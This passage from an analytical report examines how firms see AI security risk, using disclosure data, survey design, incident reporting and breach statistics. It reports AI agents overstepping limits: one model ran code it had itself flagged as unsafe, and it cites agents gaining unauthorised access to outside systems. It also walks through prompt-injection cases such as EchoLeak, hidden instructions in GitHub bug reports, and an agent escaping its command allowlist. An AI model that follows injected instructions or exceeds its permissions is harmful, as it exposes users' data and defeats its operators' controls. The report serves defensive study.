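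Only 4.3% of the 2025 reports contained a substantive disclosure of AI risk, and most of the rest named a risk area without explaining what the company was doing about it. Jaworski and Sutton counted a disclosure as substantive if it described how the risk arises and named concrete controls, systems or targets. For example, a company that reports spending £5 million to bring three systems into line with the EU AI Act by a certain date meets this standard, while one that writes only that AI regulation "may affect our compliance obligations" does not.

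Of the 2025 reports, 25.7% listed cyber security as an AI risk, but these passages commonly covered criminals using AI for phishing and fraud as well as attacks on AI systems. Risks from third parties and the supply chain appeared in 12.2%, up from 0.3% in 2020. Outside AI providers were mentioned in 19.2%. Microsoft was named in 98 reports, Google in 47, Amazon in 42 and OpenAI in 38, and another 65 indicated that the company relied on a provider but did not name it. More companies therefore told shareholders that they depended on an AI supplier than described that dependence as a risk.

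This would fit the service view, but the evidence is thin. A company may have excellent controls that it doesn't describe, and it has good reasons to be vague, since details of its weaknesses could help attackers, alarm investors or lead to a lawsuit. Jaworski and Sutton checked the model against one person's labels for 474 passages. It found nearly all the mentions of risk but agreed much less well with the labels on which category each risk belonged to, so their figures for the supply chain and cyber security are less reliable than the headline ones.

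Only 6.4% of the 2025 reports from companies on AIM, the London Stock Exchange's market for smaller firms, mentioned AI as a risk, compared with 57.8% of those from main-market companies. The telephone surveys show the same pattern by company size. AIM companies also face lighter reporting rules, so they may worry about AI just as much but write less about it.

American filings show a similar rise. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025) examined more than 30,000 annual filings and found that the share of companies mentioning AI risk grew from 4% in 2020 to over 43% in 2024. Many of the disclosures were generic or gave little detail on how the company reduced the risk. Some also mentioned security risks. In January 2026, for example, Meta warned investors about "prompt injection, errors, and other issues related to AI agents".

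Such warnings may not reveal what a company knows about its own systems. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier research which found that companies' cyber security warnings were associated with later breaches. That link weakened after the US Securities and Exchange Commission issued guidance in 2011, because companies began to disclose the risk whether or not they were particularly exposed. AI disclosures may be going the same way, as lawyers copy a paragraph about AI into every report.

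One study compared US filings with 1,901 recorded AI incidents and found that, in half of them, the company had never disclosed that type of risk. Filings covered the relevant type of risk in 67% of cases where a system failed, made an error or came under attack. That figure is generous, because nearly half of the matches checked relied on a general sentence about the company's AI as a whole. Companies revised their warnings to reflect what had happened after only 1% of the incidents. Warnings in these filings are therefore poor evidence that a company has examined its own AI closely.

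### Questions that would measure a mental model

Researchers could ask about mental models in a phone survey, and DSIT's questionnaires already contain most of what they would need. DSIT asked firms why they had no AI practices, what they expected from AI companies and whether buying from established companies made them feel protected. The first two questions were open-ended and about AI, but the third offered a clear choice and was about software in general. A better survey would offer each firm clear choices about one AI system, so that a firm can't count as both a buyer and a builder.

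| Question for the firm | What the answer would show |
|---|---|
| Which AI system matters most to your work, and did you buy it, commission it or build it? | How the firm acquired the system its other answers refer to |
| If a customer's email tricked that system into revealing another customer's details, who could have prevented it? | Whether the firm sees a job for itself, its supplier, its IT provider or nobody |
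| Who would pay for the investigation and any compensation? | Whether it expects to bear the loss |
| Does this system need any security work that your other software doesn't? If so, what? | Whether it holds the software view or the system view |
| When did someone last read its logs, try to trick it or ask the supplier what had changed? | What the firm does, with a date that is harder to exaggerate than a yes |

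Each list of answers should include "we haven't thought about it". Otherwise people will pick a view on the spot to be helpful, and the researchers will record one of the three views for many firms that have none. Interviewers should ask for an explanation in the respondent's own words before reading out any options. They should also ask half of the firms about their practices first and the other half about responsibility first, since someone who has just admitted to having no tests may decide that testing must be the supplier's job.

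Cost is the main obstacle to a survey comparing these views. If 24% of firms with the service view and 36% of those with the system view had AI-specific practices, a survey would need about 225 firms with each view for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Ipsos reached perhaps 500 AI-using businesses in late 2025. Dividing them equally among the three views and a group with no view would put 125 in each group, enough to detect only a gap as wide as 24% against 40%. Four groups of 225 would require 900 AI users. At an adoption rate of 21%, Ipsos would need to interview about 4,300 businesses to find them, twice as many as it did. Recruiting more medium and large firms, which adopt AI more often, would reduce the number of interviews but leave out most of the lettings agencies.

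DSIT could get a preliminary answer at almost no cost from data it already has. Ipsos asked the same people whether they relied on established software companies for protection and whether their firm had practices for managing AI risks, if it was using or considering AI. DSIT reported the two results separately, but comparing them among firms of similar size would show whether those that trust established companies are less likely to have such practices. The comparison couldn't establish that the trust came first, and it would use a belief about software in place of one about AI.

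## What incidents and penetration tests show about where protection failed

Surveys can show how many firms test or monitor their AI, but not whether the firms that do neither are harmed. If intruders rarely get in through suppliers, leaving security to them may be a sound choice. If most losses begin with leaked passwords and badly configured servers, the insurer's head of IT can protect the assistant with the security programme she already runs. The extra work that the system view recommends is worth most if attackers get in by misleading the model. Incidents are the obvious evidence of how attackers get in, but organisations report few of them and describe them in different ways.

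### What counts as an AI security incident

*Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues, 2024) proposed a standard form for reporting AI security incidents. Two of the group, Bieringer and Kathrin Grosse, had earlier led the interviews in which AI developers drew their systems. In mid-2024 the group asked twelve experts, from fields such as AI red-teaming and market oversight, what a report should contain, then revised its draft over several rounds of feedback. In late 2025 the proposal became the basis for an ETSI standard on exchanging such information.

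They define an incident as an event that affects the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system and leads to harm. The harm can be to people's health, critical infrastructure, property, communities, the environment or legally protected rights. A vulnerability is a weakness that could lead to an incident. The form records vulnerabilities separately because one may cause many incidents, and one incident may involve several vulnerabilities. For each vulnerability, the reporter describes the model and its version, what the system is for and where in the supply chain the weakness arose. The supply-chain entry is the closest the form comes to recording which party failed.

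Suppose a hidden line in an email makes an insurer's AI assistant put another customer's policy details into a draft. If an employee sends the draft, the insurer has had an AI security incident, but if the employee notices the details and deletes it, nobody is harmed and the insurer has only a vulnerability to record. A firm that checks its drafts well will therefore report fewer incidents than a careless firm, but only if the careless firm notices the incidents it has.

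Incidents are harder to document when they involve an AI agent, because an agent's mistake can build up over many steps. With a simpler system, one input and one output may explain what happened. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) draws on 23 experts to work out what else a report on a compromised agent should include. It recommends recording everything the agent read, any changes to its memory, the tools it could have used and those it did use, and whose permissions it had for each action. The report should also include how much freedom the agent had on paper and how much it had during the incident.

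If the insurer's claims agent paid a false claim, such a record could show whether an email had misled it, a tool had returned false data, or an employee without authority to approve claims had asked it to pay. The insurer would need a different control in each case. The proposal is preliminary, however, and Pustozerova and colleagues do not resolve how to store so much material cheaply or reconcile the record with privacy law.

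They also separate attacks on agents from cases where the agent itself did the damage. For the second kind, they cite recent incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic in which agents went beyond their intended limits and gained unauthorised access to outside systems. A firm that uses no AI could still be the victim of an agent like that.

### What goes unreported

In July 2026 Bieringer and colleagues compared nine collections of AI incidents and vulnerabilities. Few of the nine concentrate on AI security. The largest, run by the OECD, had more than 16,600 entries, but it covers every kind of harm involving AI. Most of the collections draw on news articles and research papers, with little from the organisations that suffered the incidents. Only one included anonymous reports from practitioners, and it had 32 entries.

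Legal duties will fill only some of the gap. The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, but Pustozerova and colleagues point out that this duty depends on harm. A provider that discovered an attacker had been controlling its agent would not have to report it under that rule unless one of the listed harms had followed. The Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs may also be too short, because someone who plants false information in an agent's memory a little at a time could finish after the earliest logs have been deleted.

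Companies keep quiet about incidents partly because they fear exposing trade secrets. Pustozerova and colleagues consider an attacker who breaks into a company so that the resulting report will reveal its confidential information. They point to European aviation as a better model. Its rules combine compulsory and voluntary reporting, remove identifying details and avoid punishing the person who reports.

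Differences in detection also distort the record. As an invented example, suppose 1,000 firms each lose a customer's details in one year to an instruction hidden in an email. If 2% of them notice, and a quarter of those say so publicly, the public learns of five cases. In the same year, thieves use keys stolen from one supplier to take data from 700 of its customers, and the supplier tells them all. Anyone counting from news reports would think stolen keys had harmed 140 times as many firms as hidden instructions, although hidden instructions had harmed 300 more.

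### EchoLeak

The best-known flaw in an AI product sold to firms was in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches an employee's emails and files to answer questions. Researchers at Aim Labs named the flaw EchoLeak. An attacker could email an employee instructions worded as if for a human reader, which got them past Microsoft's filter. When the employee later asked Copilot a work question, it could retrieve the email along with confidential material, follow the instructions and put the material into a link or image that sent it to the attacker. The employee didn't have to click on anything.

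Aim Labs reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft Copilot targeted in first “zero-click” attack on an AI agent*, and said it had no evidence that anyone had exploited it. The flaw had a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. In its June advisory, Microsoft told customers that they didn't need to do anything, SecurityWeek reported.

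This is close to an ideal outcome under the service view. Outside experts found the problem, and the supplier fixed it once for everybody, including firms like the lettings agency that would never have heard of it. But customers spent about four months using a product with a critical flaw they knew nothing about. Windows Central attributed the exposure to Copilot's default configuration, which the supplier also chose. Customers could have reduced the danger beforehand by limiting which files and mailboxes Copilot searched, though this would have made it less useful.

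The supplier might have caught the flaw sooner if it had treated its product as the system view recommends. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, wrote that researchers had already seen the same pattern in a dozen products. Each combined private data, text from outsiders and a way to send information out, the combination that practitioners' working rule warns against. The fix didn't end the problem. Pustozerova and colleagues list later flaws in AI agents, including ShareLeak, a flaw with a 2026 catalogue number in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's product for building agents.

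No one knows of a victim, so on Bieringer and colleagues' definition EchoLeak is a vulnerability and not an incident.

### The Salesloft Drift thefts

Drift is an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites to talk to visitors. Many connected it to Salesforce, where they keep customer records. For each connection, Salesloft, the company behind Drift, held a token, which is a stored key that lets one program into another without a password. In August 2025 attackers got hold of these tokens.

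From at least 8 to 18 August, the attackers exported large amounts of data from customers' Salesforce accounts, then searched it for passwords and keys to other systems. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), which reports Google's investigation, found that the thefts did not stem from a flaw in Salesforce's core platform. An update on 28 August added that the attackers had also read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts connected to Drift. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 organisations that the thefts might have affected.

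It is debatable whether this was an AI security incident, because nobody had to mislead the chatbot, and a thief with the stored keys of an ordinary scheduling software company could have done much the same. The incident still matters to anyone deciding how to secure a purchased assistant, because the insurer's supplier would hold a similar key to the insurer's mailbox.

One victim, the internet infrastructure and security company Cloudflare, found that the attackers had entered its Salesforce account on 12 August and spent several days learning how the account was organised (Cloudflare, 2025). On 17 August they copied the text of its customer support cases in just over three minutes and deleted the record of the export. Salesloft cancelled the tokens on 20 August and put a notice on its website. Cloudflare heard from Salesforce and Salesloft on 23 August, six days after the theft, and told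 its own customers on 2 September. It found 104 access keys to its services in the stolen text and replaced them. It saw no sign that anyone had misused them.

Cloudflare apologised to customers and wrote, "We are responsible for the choice of tools we use." It now advises organisations to give each connected application the least access it needs, restrict the addresses it can connect from, replace keys regularly and watch for unusually large exports. This was standard security advice before companies used AI chatbots. A tool for talking to website visitors probably didn't need to read every support case, though Cloudflare doesn't explain how it had set the permissions.

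### The customer that the same attack missed

Okta, which sells login software, also used Drift, and the attackers had its token. They failed to get in because Okta's Salesforce account accepted connections only from approved internet addresses. Okta's *The Salesloft incident* calls this the single most important control that prevented a breach. Okta found the attempts in its logs after hearing about the compromise.

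The supplier failed both companies in the same way but the outcomes differed, which makes this unusually good evidence. It suggests that a customer's own settings can matter even when the supplier has lost the keys. But Okta is describing its own success in a field where it sells products, and a comparison of two companies isn't a controlled experiment. To measure how much the restriction helped, investigators would need to know how many of the targeted customers had it and how many of those still lost data.

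Other customers had an understandable reason for not setting such limits. The work is manual, often laborious, and needs help from every supplier in the chain, CyberScoop reported. A firm with 80 connected applications might have to ask 80 suppliers which addresses they use, and ask again whenever an address changes.

SpyCloud, a former Salesloft customer, also lost data, apparently because nobody had deactivated its token when the contract ended, according to Trend Micro. Either company could have cancelled the token, since a connection can usually be closed from either end. Checking an inventory of connected applications against the list of current suppliers would have exposed the leftover token.

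Attackers repeated the method from late October 2025, stealing tokens through Gainsight, another business application connected to Salesforce, and using them against an undisclosed number of customers. Okta also used Gainsight, and its *First Drift, now Gainsight* reports that Okta's controls protected it again. Removing Drift after the first theft would not, by itself, have made a firm any safer against the second.

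### Losses further along the chain

For two companies mentioned earlier, the weak point was a component or a supplier's supplier. Mixpanel, OpenAI's analytics supplier, might have stopped the text-message fraud of November 2025 with better staff training and login controls. OpenAI could have limited the damage by sending Mixpanel less personal information, but OpenAI's business customers could not have taken either measure.

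LiteLLM had two security incidents in 2026: malware in its package and a flaw that attackers exploited within 36 hours. Its developers were best placed to protect the package and correct the flaw. The organisations using it could limit the harm, but guarding against one problem can increase exposure to the other. A firm that waits a week before installing any new version may avoid a malicious release that someone else discovers on the second day, but the delay would also expose it to an attacker who needs 36 hours to exploit a known flaw. Firms can handle this by delaying routine releases and installing urgent security fixes at once, as long as someone reads the announcements of those fixes.

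| Case | What failed | Who could have prevented or limited it | View that would have prompted the missing control |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak, 2025 (no known victims) | Copilot followed instructions in an email and could pass data out | Microsoft could close the route. Customers could limit what Copilot searched. | System view, at the supplier first |
| Salesloft Drift, August 2025 | Attackers obtained stored tokens, which most customers' accounts accepted from any address | Salesloft could protect the tokens. Customers could restrict their use. | Software view |
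| Mixpanel, November 2025 | Attackers tricked their way in through employees | Mixpanel could protect its staff's accounts. OpenAI could share less data. | Software view, at OpenAI and Mixpanel |
| LiteLLM malware, March 2026 | Attackers got malware into a trusted package | The developers could guard their releases. Users could delay new versions and limit the keys it held. | Software view, with an inventory that covers AI packages |
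| LiteLLM flaw, 2026 | Attackers moved within 36 hours | The developers could fix it. Users could update at once. | Software view |

The entry for Drift customers is partly inference, since only Okta has explained publicly what its settings did. Cloudflare, OpenAI and the firms using Copilot all heard about the problem from somebody else. Okta's logs held the evidence, but Okta looked for it only after a warning. Customers' monitoring may still help work out what happened, as at Cloudflare, where investigators reconstructed the theft from records the attackers had failed to delete.

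### Two penetration tests

Penetration tests can find failures that no victim has noticed. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* describes tests that a team at IBM Research ran on two commercial agent products in 2025. Most research on agents uses open-source software, whereas the developers of these products could be expected to follow stricter coding standards and reviews.

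One AI assistant helped programmers fix bugs on GitHub, where developers store and discuss code. When a project's owner tagged a bug report, one set of agents located the fault and another could write a correction for the owner to approve. The testers had the application's code and a separate copy of the assistant to attack. They found that a stranger who could only file bug reports could hide instructions in them. The instructions were invisible on the page the owner read, but the assistant received the raw text. If a report described an error that didn't match the code, the assistant often relied on the report rather than the code. An attacker could therefore influence the correction it proposed.

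The assistant could run only commands on an approved list, but some of those could start others that weren't on it. The testers used this to take control of the area of the server where the assistant ran, and from there they could reach stored copies of other customers' projects. The assistant also explained why attempts had failed, so an attacker could have practised on their own project before attacking somebody else's.

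The other product was a platform where customers could build and publish chat agents. It included two tools that ran code. When the testers asked for code that would give them control of the server, the model identified it as possibly unsafe, then wrote and ran it anyway. The second tool ran the user's code directly, bypassing the model. The server could contact any address on the internet and held certificates and details of internal systems. It also kept data between sessions, so one customer might have found data left by another.

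Testers found excessive access and weak isolation in both the GitHub assistant and the agent platform, and asked the developers what they had relied on for protection. The GitHub assistant's developers had relied partly on the user, who by tagging a report was "consenting to any and all actions performed by the agent". But users couldn't meaningfully consent to instructions they couldn't see. The developers had also relied on the list of approved commands and on the security of the company's cloud, which had safely hosted other applications. The agent platform's developers expected customers to add their own safeguards before putting an agent to real use.

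The cloud is the most informative example for the software view. Its monitoring was designed to catch unusual behaviour, but it raised no alarm because the agent's actions came from a trusted internal service. The insurer's monitoring could fail in the same way. Yet the testers' main remedies for limiting the damage are conventional, such as low-privilege accounts, limits on outside connections and removal of stored secrets. The testers also describe many agent vulnerabilities as weaknesses that recur from earlier computing systems. The developers had trusted their ordinary security programme but applied little of it to the agent.

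The team tests products regularly but chose to publish only two tests, both of agents that could run code, which is more dangerous than drafting emails. It doesn't say how many other tests it ran or whether any found nothing serious. The published tests show what can go wrong in a professionally built product, but they can't be used to estimate how often it does.

In February 2026 the researchers reviewed the code of a third system, OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that people control through messaging apps. It had far more protection than either commercial product, including closed environments for some of its tools and approval lists for who could talk to it, which suggests that developers have learned something since. But its main session still ran with all the user's privileges by default, so a hidden instruction could in theory make it switch off its defences. The approval rules had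 also become complicated enough that users might weaken them by mistake.

### What breach studies count

IBM's annual breach study is the best-known attempt to total the losses. The Ponemon Institute, a research firm, carried out the 2026 edition for IBM, covering 602 organisations breached between March 2025 and February 2026. The headline figure in IBM's *One in Four Malicious Breaches are AI-Enabled* (2026) counts breaches in which criminals used AI, mostly to impersonate people or create malware. It does not measure the security of the victims' own AI.

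Of these organisations, all of which had already suffered a breach, 21% reported a security incident involving an AI model or application, up from 13% in the survey's previous edition. Emerging Europe's *Policy without control* (2026) gives both figures and notes that each year's sample is different. If one firm in 20 had a breach in a year, 21% of those would be about 1% of all firms.

Compromised applications, plug-ins and interfaces made up 27% of the incident types reported, and badly configured cloud services another 27%. Each share represents about 34 of the roughly 126 organisations that reported an AI incident. IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) concludes that many of these breaches came from weaknesses around the model rather than flaws in a particular model.

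The cost figures give less support to the software view. Breaches involving prompt injection cost an average of $5.89 million, and those in which attackers reconstructed a model's training data from its answers cost $6.07 million. Breaches through compromised connected applications and plug-ins cost $4.37 million, below the overall average of $4.99 million. If prompt injection accounted for more than about 20% of AI incidents, it would have cost these organisations more in total than compromised plug-ins did. Each average could be based on only a couple of dozen breaches, so one very expensive case could change the order.

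The categories also overlap. An attacker might hide an instruction in a document that reaches the assistant through a plug-in, then use access that a careless administrator had left open. That one breach would involve prompt injection, a plug-in and a configuration mistake. The respondent's choice of label would partly reflect how they thought about AI. For example, a head of IT who holds the software view would probably remember the open permission.

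IBM also reports that 92% of organisations with an AI-related breach lacked proper access controls for AI. Across the whole sample, 40% applied access controls to AI models and data. These figures imply that about 49% of organisations without an AI breach had such controls, compared with 8% of those with one. Hindsight may explain some of the difference, since respondents whose AI system has just leaked data are unlikely to call its controls proper. The two questions may also have differed in wording.

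Incident rates were similar for open-source models and those from outside suppliers, which IBM takes to mean that how a firm manages AI matters more than whether it builds or buys it. If suppliers secured AI much better than their customers could, buyers should have fewer incidents. But firms that can run their own models probably also have better security staff, which could hide a real advantage of buying from suppliers.

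Emerging Europe lists further reasons for caution. The Ponemon Institute chose organisations by judgement, so its results have no margins of error, and it thought its sample favoured those with mature security programmes. It estimated costs instead of taking them from accounting records. IBM sells several of the products that come out well in its findings. The figures for AI breaches also depend on which causes are listed as options. According to ASIS International's *Global Data Breach Costs Drop*, supply-chain compromises were the most common cause of AI security incidents in the 2025 edition.

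### Judging the views with hindsight

After an incident, the missing control looks obvious. In July 2025, restricting the addresses that could use Drift's token was only one of dozens of worthwhile security projects open to Cloudflare. A fair test of a view is whether someone who held it would have prioritised the control beforehand. Cloudflare's staff know security far better than most and had not added the restriction, so it is hard to believe that the software view alone would have led an ordinary firm to choose Okta's settings.

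The view of AI systems as software still fits the known losses best. Attackers who stole data through Drift, Mixpanel and LiteLLM's databases targeted keys, employees and unpatched programs. Pustozerova and colleagues cite research finding that attackers overwhelmingly prefer easy, reliable methods, such as phishing and stolen passwords, to sophisticated attacks on models. But prompt injection by email is also easy, and that preference may not last as more firms connect assistants to their mailboxes.

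The cases that support the system view are mostly flaws that researchers found before anyone is known to have used them. Attackers may not be interested, or victims may not have noticed. The penetration tests make the second explanation more credible, because existing monitoring missed the attacks in those tests. The tests also give the system view a narrower role than its supporters might like. Someone had to recognise that a stranger's bug report could control the agent, but older methods would then have contained most of the damage.

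The service view works best for customers who are least able to protect themselves. No small firm could have repaired Copilot, for example. The drawback is that a break-in at one supplier can expose hundreds of customers at once, as the Drift thefts did. Public cases probably exaggerate this drawback, because a theft from 700 firms makes the news and the attacks that a supplier blocks do not. They may also hide the benefit, because nobody can count the small firms that would have lost their data if they had run the software themselves.

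Some AI incidents happen where nobody in the organisation has decided how to think about the AI system. In the 2026 breach study, 43% of organisations reported security incidents involving shadow AI (AI they hadn't approved), up from 20% a year earlier, according to Emerging Europe. That is twice the share that reported an incident involving an AI model or application, so the two counts measure different things. Staff who paste customer records into a free chatbot may leak data without anyone attacking an AI system. Only 29% of the organisations regularly checked for shadow AI, and the rest may have had incidents that they didn't know to report.
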